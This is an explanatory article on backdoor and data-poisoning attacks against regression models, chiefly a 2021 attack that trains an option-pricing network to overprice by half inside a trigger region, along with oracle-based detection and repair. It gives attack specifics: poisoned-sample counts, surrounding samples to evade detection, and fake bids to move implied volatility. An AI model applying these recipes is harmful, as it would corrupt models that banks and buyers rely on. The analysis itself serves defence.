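# Backdoor attacks on regression models and price predictors

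## What a backdoor does to a model that predicts a number

A backdoor attack on a regression model plants hidden behaviour in a model that predicts a number, such as the price of a house or financial option, or the angle of a driver's head. On ordinary inputs, the model predicts about as accurately as one without a backdoor. When the input contains a particular pattern, the prediction shifts by an amount, or to a value, that the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers first built such attacks against classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Most of the vocabulary still comes from that work, and some of it fits poorly when the output is a price.

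### Regression, training and error

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two common kinds of predictive model, classification models, which output discrete labels, and regression models, which output continuous values. House valuation is a familiar example of regression. The property website Zillow publishes a "Zestimate" of the value of more than 110 million American homes. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network computes it from facts such as floor area, location, number of bedrooms, tax assessments and earlier sales. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights.

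Training sets those weights. The developer collects examples, each of which pairs an input x (the facts about a house) with a target y (the price it sold for), and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's prediction f(x) lies close to y across the whole collection. "Close" needs a definition, and two are standard. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the misses, and mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares:

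MAE = (1/N) Σ |y − f(x)|

MSE = (1/N) Σ (y − f(x))²

*Linear regression*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a car that gets 24 miles per gallon when the model predicts 23.1. The error is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, and mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares. Suppose one model misses four points out of ten by 1 each, and another misses two out of ten by 2 each. Both have an MAE of 0.4, but the MSE is 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, because squaring makes a miss of 2 count four times as much as a miss of 1. Training on MSE therefore pulls a model harder towards examples that lie far from the rest, which matters to an attacker who can add unusual examples to the training data.

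### From a wrong class to a shifted number

The standard example of a backdoor attack uses a road sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied training photographs of stop signs, added a small yellow square to the sign in each copy, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained a network on them along with the original data. The network then classed 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a routine test would have shown little wrong. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it.

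The yellow square is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the hidden behaviour, and the hidden behaviour is the backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted theirs by data poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. For a model that reads a row of numbers, the trigger can instead be a region of values. The 2021 attack on an option-pricing network used a certain range of volatility and interest rate.

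A backdoor's success is easy to count in a classifier because the model either makes the error the attacker wants, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or it doesn't. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate for classifiers as the probability that the model assigns an input with the trigger to the attacker's class.

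Practically every predicted house price differs from the true value, with or without an attacker, so an error alone doesn't reveal a backdoor. Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* reports a median error of 7.49% for homes not on the market, a little over a year after the neural model launched in June 2021. That is 22,470 dollars on a house that sells for 300,000 dollars. Half of the estimates for these homes miss by a larger percentage, and the misses fall above and below the sale price about equally often. An estimate of 330,000 dollars for the same house is therefore unremarkable. NIST's description of backdoor poisoning doesn't quite fit regression, because it says the attack makes a model "misclassify" inputs that contain the trigger, and a regressor doesn't predict classes.

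Because a regression model has no wrong class to check for, an attack counts as successful when the prediction falls within a stated tolerance of the output the attacker wanted. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft on a model that estimates head position, *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Using the WaNet Method*, Styslavski (2024) counted a triggered prediction as a success if it fell within 5 degrees of the attacker's angle. An ordinary error can also fall within the tolerance by chance, so in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, a study of models that forecast traffic, weather and electricity use, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, which they call the implanted effect. It is harder to decide how large a shift should make a defender suspicious, but clean data can help.

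Classifiers and regressors also differ in how they produce their output. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score (the arg max). Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw two consequences from this in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*. First, a defender of a classifier can take each class in turn and search for a small pattern that makes the model assign every input to that class. Ten classes require ten searches, but a continuous output has no such list of targets to try. Second, a trigger in a classifier only has to push one score above the others, because arg max then discards any influence from the rest of the input. A regressor has no such step, so everything in its last layer contributes to the number. The real features of a house still affect the predicted price when the trigger is present, unless training has taught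 the network to cancel their effect.

### Three effects on the price of a house

Write f for the backdoored model, x for an ordinary input, and A for the operation that inserts the trigger, so that A(x) is the same input with the trigger in it. An absolute shift adds a set amount D to the prediction:

f(A(x)) = f(x) + D

A relative shift multiplies the prediction by a set factor m:

f(A(x)) = m f(x)

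A fixed-target attack gives the same output t whatever the input was:

f(A(x)) = t

All three have been goals of published work.

*Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* (2024) pursued the first against a model that scores the quality of photographs. The attacker has no access to the training process and only poisons a share of the training data, so that the trained model moves a triggered photograph's score from y to y + αΔ. The parameter α sets both the strength of the trigger and the size of the shift. Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, pursued the second by multiplying the true prices in their poisoned examples by m. Du and colleagues define the third, with a vector as the target when the model outputs several numbers.

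Now take D = 30,000 dollars, m = 1.1 and t = 500,000 dollars, and two houses.

| Effect | Ordinary prediction 300,000 | Ordinary prediction 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift, plus 30,000 | 330,000 | 80,000 |
| Relative shift, times 1.1 | 330,000 | 55,000 |
| Fixed target, always 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

On a $300,000 house, an absolute shift of $30,000 and a relative shift of 10% have the same effect, so someone who tests the model only on houses near that price can't tell them apart. On a $50,000 house, the absolute shift raises the price by 60%, which a buyer would probably query, while the relative shift adds $5,000 and still looks like an ordinary prediction error. A fixed target of $500,000 multiplies the price of that house by ten but cuts the price of a $2 million house by three quarters, so it doesn't suit an attacker who wants every house overpriced.

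Whether a backdoor shifts a prediction by a relative or an absolute amount depends partly on the units of the model's output. A developer might train the model on the natural logarithms of prices if the prices span a wide range. Multiplying the predicted price by 1.1 then adds about 0.095 to the model's output, so a relative shift in dollars is an absolute shift in the output.

The effect also depends on what the model can express. A linear model computes a weighted sum w·x, so adding a fixed pattern p to the input gives w·x + w·p. This changes every house's predicted price by the same amount, w·p, so a fixed pattern can only produce an absolute shift. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes an attack that still gets a fixed output from a linear regressor, because the attacker recomputes the strength of the pattern for each input.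 In the house example, the pattern would have to add 200,000 dollars to the first house's predicted price and 450,000 to the second's. A neural network's response to a fixed trigger can vary with the rest of the input, so the same trigger can in principle produce any of the three effects.

Styslavski covers adding D, multiplying by m and replacing with t in a single form, in which the trigger applies a chosen function to the output that a clean model would have given. The form uses "approximately equal" rather than "equal", and the formulas above should be read the same way, since a trained model only approximates the outputs it was trained to give.

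### What the attacker wants, and the ways in

The attacker's first aim is normal error on clean data, meaning examples with no trigger and correct target values. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who outsources training and accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some minimum. For a regressor, the customer would set a maximum MSE or MAE instead. The second aim is a controlled change in predictions on triggered data. Li and colleagues state both aims for regression: error on the clean test set should hardly change, and as many triggered predictions as possible should fall between m − 0.1 and m + 0.1 times the true price. They add that the attacker wants to achieve this with few poisoned examples.

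The first aim is easier to achieve than it sounds because the test error is an average. If one test house in a thousand happened to carry the trigger and the model overpriced each of these by 30,000 dollars, the mean absolute error (MAE) over the whole test set would rise by at most 30 dollars.

The three main ways to plant a backdoor are poisoning the training data, controlling the training procedure, and directly changing a pretrained model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes data poisoning as the common method and the other two as more complex alternatives.

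In data poisoning, the attacker alters part of the victim's training data and does not otherwise interfere with training. Obioma and colleagues assume an attacker who rewrites short stretches of some of the series in a forecasting dataset. In a house-price example, a hundred otherwise identical houses might have sold for 300,000 dollars each. The attacker inserts the trigger into ten of the records and raises their prices to 330,000. A model that could not detect the trigger would minimise its MSE by predicting the average, 303,000, for all hundred. A model that can detect it reduces the error to zero by predicting 330,000 when the trigger is present and 300,000 otherwise. Ordinary training therefore favours the backdoor, and the attacker does not need to change the algorithm. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the inputs and leaves the target values alone. NIST notes that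 this typically needs more poisoned examples but assumes a more realistic attacker.

An attacker who can tamper with the training run has more freedom. *CatBack* (2025), an attack on models that read tables, calls one version "code poisoning". The attacker modifies the training software so that it inserts the trigger into some of the data as it loads. The stored dataset stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. If the victim hires a contractor to train the model, the contractor can change any setting or set weights by hand.

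Finally, an attacker can train a backdoored regressor and publish it on a model-sharing site or sell it to a developer, as Styslavski describes. Retraining such a model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues backdoored a network that classified American road signs, then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, so the backdoor still had an effect, though a weaker one than in the original network.

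However the backdoor is inserted, the trigger has to appear in a later input. When the trigger is a region of market conditions, as in the work of Li and colleagues, the attacker can wait for most of those conditions to arise and manipulate only the last one. So NIST slightly overstates the case for regression when it calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

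### Two attacks that resemble a backdoor

Some poisoning aims only to make a model inaccurate. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and against a regressor it can mean choosing the poisoned examples that raise the MSE as much as possible. The damage affects all predictions, so ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. A backdoor is designed to avoid this detection. Availability poisoning doesn't need false values. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could add many correctly priced examples from one small region, so that training on MSE would concentrate on that region and errors might grow everywhere else.

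The other related attack, the adversarial example, leaves training alone. The attacker slightly alters an input to throw off a trained model that nobody has tampered with. The attack in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) works on regressors that rate the emotions in music. It starts from a test input and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, while staying within a small distance of the original. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes the result as an "incommensurate" change in the prediction, so here too success is judged by the size of the change, rather than by a wrong class as it is for classifiers. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to find a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas someone who plants a backdoor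 picks the trigger first and has the model trained to respond to it.

One way to separate the pattern's own effect from the backdoor's is to show the same pattern to a model without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues did this with the yellow square, in a version of the attack that made the network assign signs to random wrong classes. The square lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%, so nearly all of the second drop came from the backdoor.

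This comparison with a clean model matters even more for regressors, because a trigger made of ordinary field values can have a legitimate effect. Obioma and colleagues allow for this in forecasting, where a trigger may change what would naturally have come next. Suppose the trigger on a house record includes a third bathroom. A clean model might correctly add 12,000 dollars for the bathroom. If the backdoored model adds 42,000, the backdoor accounts for the other 30,000, but the two amounts can't be separated using the backdoored model's output alone.

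## Option pricing, 2021: a network trained to overprice by half

A slower program can compute the correct option price for any input, so a defender can separate a trigger's legitimate effect on the price from the backdoor's. Li and colleagues call such a program an oracle, and they use one both to set the false prices in their 2021 attack and to find them in their defence.

### Why banks train networks to price options

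An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price (the strike) at or before a fixed date (the maturity). Some options have a pricing formula. For many others, a bank has to solve a differential equation on a grid of share prices and dates, or run a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random paths for the share price and averages the option's payoff over them. Both methods are slow, but traders need almost instant prices when markets move, as Cobb, Hao and Liu point out in *Neural Networks with Local Converging Inputs for Efficient Options Pricing Models* (2026), and the numerical work grows exponentially with the number of assets the option depends on.

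A neural network can be trained in advance to reproduce the solver's prices. Ferguson and Green (2018), in *Deeply Learning Derivatives*, measured the speedup at Scotiabank on an option that depends on the worst performer among six shares. A simulation with 100,000 paths per option took a little over ten minutes to value their test set on a 24-core server. A network of similar accuracy took less than 6 milliseconds on a graphics card. Generating the training prices beforehand took about a week, and training the network took between three hours and a week, but the bank does this work only once.

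In June 2021 a trade article, *Deep XVAs and the promise of super-fast pricing*, reported that banks were turning to such networks. The speed gain is still large. In *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* (2026), a simulation takes 0.95 seconds to price an option, and a trained network takes 0.00019 seconds.

The network learns whatever prices are in its training file. The solver normally supplies these, but an insider or a contractor who prepares the data could change some of them. Van den Berg (2026), in *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks*, says that fast pricing networks come with no guarantee on their error. The paper's proposed remedy traces the error to noise in the simulated training data, the size of the network, how well the data cover the inputs, and the settings of the training algorithm, but not to deliberately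 false prices. Ferguson and Green advise trusting a network only within the input ranges it was trained on. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect against the backdoor, which lies inside those ranges.

### The option and its five inputs

Li and colleagues chose a down-and-out put. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, so it pays the difference if the share ends below that price. A down-and-out put becomes worthless if the share price falls to a set barrier before maturity. For example, if a share starts at 100 dollars, the strike is 195 and the barrier is 94, the holder receives 45 dollars if the share ends at 150 without having touched 94, and nothing if it touches 94 at any point.

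The network reads five numbers: the barrier and the strike, each relative to the current share price (the spot price), the time to maturity, the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates in a year) and the interest rate. Li and colleagues discarded samples whose barrier was not below both the strike and the spot price, since such an option is worth nothing. They rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and defined the trigger in rescaled units. Converted back, their main experiment looks like this:

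| Input | Range in training | Trigger region |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, as % of spot price | 10 to 100 | 91 to 100 |
| Strike, as % of spot price | 50 to 200 | 185 to 200 |
| Time to maturity | under a day to 5 years | 2.25 to 2.75 years |
| Volatility per year | 1% to 100% | 15.9% to 25.8% |
| Interest rate | 0% to 10% | 4.5% to 5.5% |

The example above is near the middle of the region. With a volatility of 20.8% and an interest rate of 5%, the standard formula for a barrier option on a share with constant volatility gives it a value of about 7.80 dollars. The errors Li and colleagues report imply an average of about 8.30 dollars across the region, so the conversion seems right.

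### A region of market conditions as the trigger

The base training set had 200,000 correctly priced samples, drawn at random from the full ranges. The attacker added samples from inside the trigger region and multiplied their true prices by m = 1.5, so an option worth 8 dollars was recorded at 12. Only their location marks these samples, with no added pattern like the yellow square on a stop sign.

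The region covers a tenth of the range of each input, and the rescaled barrier must lie below the rescaled strike, so only one or two of the 200,000 base samples should fall inside it. If an attacker adds 2,000 mispriced samples there, they outnumber the correctly priced ones by at least a thousand to one. As with the poisoned house prices, training on squared error pulls the prediction towards the average target, which Obioma and colleagues prove for forecasting models. Here that average is almost exactly 1.5 times the true price.

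The attacker also adds correctly priced samples around the region. A network is a fairly smooth function, so without these samples it may extend the high prices past the edge of the region, where a routine test could find them. The added samples should keep the error inside the region.

Li and colleagues imagine a trader who waits until the other conditions hold and then raises the volatility. A bank usually takes its volatility figure from the market as the *implied volatility*, the value at which a pricing formula reproduces the prices of traded options. The trader places fake bids for ordinary European options, which raises their prices and pushes the implied volatility into the trigger region. A bank that relied on the network would then value the put at about 12 dollars when it is worth 8, and anyone who sold the bank a put at that price would gain the difference.

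For the fake bids, Li and colleagues cite *Detecting price manipulation in the financial market* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2014), which analysed strategies from reported manipulation cases so that machine learning could detect them. *Manipulation in the VIX?* (Griffin and Shams, 2018) provides more relevant evidence. The VIX is an index of implied volatility calculated from S&P 500 options. When it settles, trading volume spikes in exactly the out-of-the-money options that enter the calculation, and the spikes are larger for options with more influence on the result. Griffin and Shams's test results fit manipulation better than hedging. This makes it plausible that an attacker could briefly move implied volatility, but Li and colleagues simulated no trading, and moving a particular share's volatility by a chosen amount is a different task.

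The trader may not need to move the market. Barrier, strike and maturity are terms of the contract, so someone proposing a new option can choose them. The volatility window is almost ten percentage points wide, and a share's volatility may already fall inside it. That leaves only the interest rate to chance, and rates of around 5% are not unusual.

### Results for two trigger regions

The network had five hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. Li and colleagues tested each trained version on 10,000 ordinary options and 10,000 from the trigger region. They counted a triggered price as a success if it fell between 1.4 and 1.6 times the true price. They repeated the series with a higher volatility window, from 25.8% to 35.7%. In the table, which combines both series, "success" is the attack success rate and "clean MSE" is the error on ordinary options.

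| Mispriced samples | Surrounding samples | Success, lower window | Clean MSE, lower window | Success, higher window | Clean MSE, higher window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.0307 | 0.4% | 0.0307 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 97.0% | 0.0399 | 95.2% | 0.0291 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 87.6% | 0.0369 | 88.3% | 0.0343 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 95.4% | 0.0379 | 89.2% | 0.0345 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 96.5% | 0.0315 | 84.9% | 0.0372 |
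| 4,000 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.0396 | 92.4% | 0.0321 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 97.6% | 0.0395 | 91.3% | 0.0289 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 98.3% | 0.0371 | 84.7% | 0.0346 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 97.2% | 0.0366 | 92.4% | 0.0329 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 98.1% | 0.0291 | 95.7% | 0.0301 |

In the lower window, Li and colleagues prefer the version of the attack with 2,000 mispriced and 8,000 surrounding samples, which together make up about 5% of the training set. The poisoned network put 96.5% of triggered prices in the target band, compared with 0.4% for the unpoisoned network, while the MSE on clean data rose only from 0.0307 to 0.0315. It priced 99.99% of triggered options too high, compared with 53% for the unpoisoned network.

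The backdoor adds about $4.16 to the price, some 38 times the unpoisoned network's average error of 11 cents. Li and colleagues define the attack for any m above 1.1 but report results only for 1.5. They say a smaller m might be enough for a practical attack. A separate problem is how small a shift a defender could still distinguish from ordinary error.

The low clean MSE is weak evidence of stealth, because a random test set of 10,000 options has at most about a one-in-ten chance of containing any options from the trigger region.

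### Are the surrounding samples necessary?

The results of the 2021 paper don't support its abstract's claim that surrounding the mispriced samples is "necessary for attack success". With no surrounding samples, 2,000 mispriced ones achieved a success rate of 97.0% in the lower window and 95.2% in the higher one. Only two of the fourteen versions with surrounding samples had a higher success rate than the version with the same number of mispriced samples alone, and one of those two was ahead by less than 0.1 percentage points.

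The case that the surrounding samples hide the attack is stronger. In the lower window, every version with them had a lower clean MSE than its counterpart without them. In the higher window, this held for only two of seven versions, and with 2,000 mispriced samples, adding the surrounding ones raised clean MSE from 0.0291 to 0.0372 and lowered the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 84.9%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that last result and recommend 4,000 mispriced and 12,000 surrounding samples for the higher window.

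It is hard to tell how much of this is noise, because the tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much it would vary if the same network were retrained. Some poisoned networks have a lower clean MSE than the unpoisoned one. The largest rise, from 0.0307 to 0.0399, is about 92 squared dollars over the whole test set. A triggered option adds about 22 squared dollars on average, so four or five options overpriced that badly among the 10,000 would account for the whole rise. These could be options near the trigger region that the backdoor also affected, which the surrounding samples are meant to prevent, or they could be ordinary errors. Prices for options just outside the region would show which, but Li and colleagues report none.

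As written, the formula for placing the surrounding samples requires maturity, volatility and interest rate each to lie just outside its trigger range. If the trigger region is pictured as a cube in those three dimensions, the samples fill only eight small boxes at its corners, about a seventh of the shell around it, and leave the faces uncovered. A trader who changes only the volatility enters through a face, so if the experiments followed the formula, the surrounding samples were missing where they would matter most for this attack.

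Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2023), two of whom co-wrote the paper, make a milder version of the claim in their textbook *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI*. They return to the option example in the chapter *Robust Deep Regression and Active Learning*, where they write that surrounding the poisoned samples makes the attack "most effective" and that the purpose is to localise the attack to evade detection. This is closer to the evidence, although "most effective" still overstates the results for the higher volatility window.

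### Searching for errors with the oracle

The defence came from a method for training unattacked networks. Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Active Learning for Deep Neural Network Regression*, wanted to find the inputs where a pricing network is most wrong, add them to the training set with correct prices, and train again. This is a form of active learning, in which the training method chooses its own new examples. Their unattacked network for a single-barrier option was off by 17 cents on average, but by $1.17 at the worst points the search found. Large local errors are therefore normal even without an attack, and the defence has to distinguish them from a backdoor.

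Write f(x) for the network's price and Z(x) for the oracle's. The squared error is E(x) = (f(x) − Z(x))². Starting from some input x₀, the search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the error rises fastest:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + sₙ ∇E(xₙ)

Here sₙ is the step size, which shrinks as the search goes on, and ∇E is the gradient, the rates at which E changes with each input. The network's part of the gradient takes little computation, because the algorithm that trains networks can also compute how the output depends on the inputs. A solver usually can't do this, so the defender has to change each of the five inputs slightly and compute a new price each time. Every step therefore takes at least six calls to the oracle. The search ends at a local maximum of the error, a set of market conditions where the network is more wrong than anywhere nearby.

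The defence then counts the training samples close to each maximum. A network often errs where it had few training examples, so Li and colleagues regard a large error there as natural. A large error among many examples is suspicious because the network should be accurate there. Something in those examples has probably trained it to give the wrong price.

They tried this on the network trained with 2,000 mispriced and 8,000 surrounding samples. The climbs started from the 10% of training samples that the network fitted worst and ended at 15,847 distinct maxima. Four were in the trigger region and two were among the surrounding samples, so some of the mispricing had spread outside the trigger region despite those samples. The six had larger errors than 98.5% of the maxima, but error size alone would leave more than 200 others equally suspicious.

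Each of the six maxima had between 1,167 and 2,215 training samples within a distance of 0.1 in rescaled units, and no other maximum had more than 500. Together the six had 3,361 different neighbours, made up of 1,823 of the 2,000 mispriced samples, 1,514 correctly priced samples that the attacker had planted, and 24 honest samples, a false-alarm rate of 0.012%.

The detection is impressive, but the backdoor was easy to find. The base data are spread evenly, and a ball of radius 0.1 would ordinarily hold perhaps ten or twenty samples. The attacker had put 10,000 in a small region, so a simple density map of the training data would have revealed the same place without the oracle. The surrounding samples, which were meant to hide the attack, made the region even denser. Li and colleagues recognise that real training sets may be less even, particularly after active learning has added its own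 clusters, and that a backdoor would then stand out less. For such cases they propose estimating the joint distribution of error and neighbour count across ordinary maxima and flagging the outliers. They didn't need to do this for their example, so this proposal remains untested.

The search can also take more oracle calls than checking every training sample. A defender with an oracle could recompute the price of each sample and remove the wrong ones, which Li and colleagues list as the first possible defence. They prefer the search because they expect it to need far fewer calls on very large training sets. In their own experiment, though, recomputing every price takes 210,000 calls, while the search runs 21,000 climbs at six calls per step and passes that number on the second step. The search would still need more calls on a larger training set if a tenth of the samples served as starting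 points. It makes more sense for a defender who knows where the training samples lie but can't see their prices, and who chooses the starting points some other way.

A bank that buys a finished network may know nothing about its training data, but it can start climbs from random inputs and then fine-tune the network on the maxima they reach, labelled with the correct prices. Li and colleagues warn that this may miss a highly localised backdoor unless the starting points are very dense. A defender would need about 200,000 random starts to expect one inside this trigger region, although a climb that starts nearby might still reach it. The textbook chapter describes the defence as a trade-off between depth (climbing to local maxima) and breadth of search.

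### A partial repair

To remove the backdoor, Li and colleagues deleted all 3,361 flagged samples, added the 15,847 maxima with their correct prices, and retrained the network. The training objective was α times the MSE on the remaining original samples plus (1 − α) times the MSE on the new ones, with α between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the results. Its last column divides the error on triggered options by their average true price of about 8.30 dollars.

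| Setting | Clean MSE | Mean absolute error on triggered options | Share of true price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.0315 | 4.16 | 50% |
| α = 0.99 | 0.0253 | 2.54 | 30% |
| α = 0.98 | 0.0367 | 1.69 | 20% |
| α = 0.93 | 0.0423 | 1.01 | 12% |
| α = 0.90 | 0.0479 | 1.33 | 16% |

Deleting the flagged samples was essential. When Li and colleagues kept them and only added the maxima, the error on triggered options stayed between 3.87 and 4.17 dollars at every setting.

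They prefer α = 0.99 because it gives the lowest error on ordinary options, and they suggest that a defender choose α by minimising the MSE on a validation set. This rule works against the repair because a validation set drawn from the full ranges will almost never contain a triggered option, so its MSE can't be used to tell whether the backdoor is still there. Of the values they tried below 1, α = 0.99 left the largest error in the trigger region, where options were still mispriced by about 30% on average. At α = 0.93 the average mispricing was 12%, but the clean MSE was about a third higher than before the repair.

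Much of the weakness comes from the 177 mispriced samples that the search missed, since only four of the added maxima lay in the trigger region to offset them. At α = 0.99, each added maximum also had only about an eighth of the weight of an original sample. Li and colleagues reasonably expect further rounds of search and retraining to remove more of the poison, but they report only one round. A defender with an oracle could also correct the flagged samples instead of deleting them. This would take 3,361 oracle calls, far fewer than the search itself, and the corrected prices in the trigger region would outnumber the remaining false ones by ten to one.

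A bank can take a simpler precaution by keeping its old solver running. CFA Institute's *Deep Learning* recommends deploying pricing networks alongside a firm's current pricers. A solver that is too slow for thousands of quotes a second may be fast enough to check one large trade before the bank signs it. This check would catch a price that is 50% too high even if no one had found the backdoor.

### Where no oracle exists

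The textbook chapter introduces its subject with house prices, a city's power consumption and financial derivatives, but it tests the attack and the defence only on the option. The defence uses what the chapter calls "query-by-synthesis" active learning, in which the search makes up inputs and queries an oracle for their correct values. This is possible for options because a pricing solver can value one that nobody has ever traded. Most regression models, however, predict something that no program can compute. Nobody can say, for example, what a house would have sold for if it had been two square metres larger and otherwise the same, and every step of the climb needs an answer of that kind.

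Substitutes for the oracle are poor. A recorded sale gives one price for one house on one date, and reflects whatever that buyer and seller happened to agree on. An appraiser can value a real house, slowly and for a fee, but an appraisal is also an estimate, and its error may be larger than the amount a modest backdoor would add. Zillow states that its automated estimate can't replace an appraisal. Checking one price model against another helps only if the second is accurate and free of the same poison. A defender can still compare predictions with recorded sales, but only for houses that have sold, and if none of them carries the trigger, the comparison won't reveal the backdoor.

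A model that recommends a drug dose is even harder to check. Doctors learn the best dose for a patient only after treatment, if at all, and they can't compare two doses on the same patient from the same starting point. The search would also need correct doses for invented patients with slightly different weights or kidney function. A published dosing formula could replace the oracle, but a hospital that trusted the formula enough to use it this way would have little reason to train the model. Defenders in these fields need methods that use only the model and a limited set of clean examples. Du and colleagues attempt this for image models by reconstructing the trigger.

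## Setting thresholds from clean data: how large a shift counts

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the target output, so they can count how often the model produces it. A defender knows neither the target nor the trigger, and can only check whether a prediction has shifted more than the model's normal behaviour would explain. The defender can use clean data to judge this, but the result depends heavily on what they measure.

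### Scoring an attack when the target is known

As a formula, the band that Li and colleagues used around the intended multiple of the true price y is:

success rate = share of triggered inputs with (m − 0.1)y ≤ f(A(x)) ≤ (m + 0.1)y

This works well at m = 1.5, but the test is much weaker for small shifts because the band stays just as wide. As m approaches 1.1, the lowest multiple in the definition, the band approaches 1.0 to 1.2 times the true price. A network that slightly overprices half of its options would score about 50% even without a backdoor. The band is also too narrow for cheap options. For an option worth 10 cents, it is 2 cents wide, while the network's ordinary error averages 11 cents.

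Other papers set the tolerance differently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a regression backdoor with two fixed amounts: a change of at most γ to the input must bring the output within β of the attacker's value. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a study of models that control robots, bases the tolerance on the data, counting a predicted movement as a match if it is within 1.5 standard deviations of the attacker's, where the standard deviation measures how much movements ordinarily vary. This tolerance is generous because, if a single output follows a normal distribution and the target is its average, 87% of ordinary outputs would count as matches. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) scores a speech model's age estimates by mean absolute error on clean recordings but requires an exact match on triggered ones, so an answer of 41 counts as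 a failure when the attacker wanted 40.

Du and colleagues avoid the choice of tolerance by averaging the distance from the target t over n triggered inputs:

attack error = (1/n) Σ |f(A(x)) − t|

A low attack error means a strong attack, but because the error is an average, it can hide differences between individual predictions. If a clean model would price ten houses at 300,000 dollars each and the attacker's target is 500,000, the attack error is 20,000 whether all ten predictions land on 480,000 or nine land exactly on the target and the tenth stays at 300,000.

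To judge repairs, Du and colleagues add the defending attack error, which uses the correct value y instead of the attacker's target t. A defender needs both measures because a repair can move predictions away from the target without making them more accurate. Du and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs barely use, on a backdoored model that estimates where a person is looking. The attack error rose from 1.31 to 6.68, but the defending attack error also rose, from 15.90 to 16.82.

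Obioma and colleagues count a forecast as a success if it lies nearer to the attacker's target than to the truth:

success rate = share of triggered inputs with |f(A(x)) − t| < |f(A(x)) − y|

The rule compares whole stretches of a forecast by their mean absolute error. For a single number, it means that the prediction has moved more than halfway to the attacker's target. The measures can disagree on the same prediction. In this table, a house is worth 300,000 dollars and the attacker wants a prediction of 330,000, so m = 1.1.

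| Triggered prediction | Inside the band (300,000 to 360,000)? | Distance from target | Nearer the target than the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302,000 | Yes | 28,000 | No |
| 316,000 | Yes | 14,000 | Yes |
| 330,000 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 365,000 | No | 35,000 | Yes |

A seller would like the last prediction best, and it does worst on two of the three measures.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

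The implanted effect removes the successes that ordinary error produces:

implanted effect = success rate with the trigger − success rate without it

Subtracting the rate measured without the trigger can make a large difference. In one attack on traffic data, 91.5% of forecasts were closer to the target than to the truth when the trigger was present, but so were about 28% without it. The implanted effect was therefore only 63.9 percentage points.

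The implanted effect understates a backdoor's success when the shift is small relative to the model's ordinary errors. Suppose a house-price model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, and a backdoor always adds exactly 30,000. The halfway point is 15,000 above the true price. Without the trigger, 23% of predictions lie above it by chance, and with the trigger 77% do, so the implanted effect is about 0.55 even though the backdoor works every time. With a standard deviation of 5,000, the same backdoor would score above 0.99. Implanted effects from two models are therefore hard to compare unless the ratio of ordinary error to shift is similar in both.

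*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a study of image classifiers, instead subtracts a clean model's success rate on the same triggered inputs. Unlike the implanted effect, this also removes any legitimate effect of the trigger. Researchers can train a clean copy, but someone who has bought a finished model usually can't.

### Which clean distribution to compare with

A defender has no value of t to put into these formulas, but can run the model on clean examples and record how much some quantity varies. Three quantities are obvious candidates.

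One reference for judging a shift is the residual on clean data, y − f(x), which shows how far predictions usually fall from the truth. It is the right reference when the defender compares a prediction with a known true value, such as a recorded sale price. Another is the spread of the predictions themselves, which is nearly useless for finding a modest shift. In a city where house prices have a standard deviation of 200,000 dollars, a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations would miss any shift below 300,000 dollars. The spread can help against a fixed-target attack, where predictions for very different houses bunch together.

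The remaining candidate is the change in the prediction when the defender makes a harmless alteration P to the input:

change = f(P(x)) − f(x)

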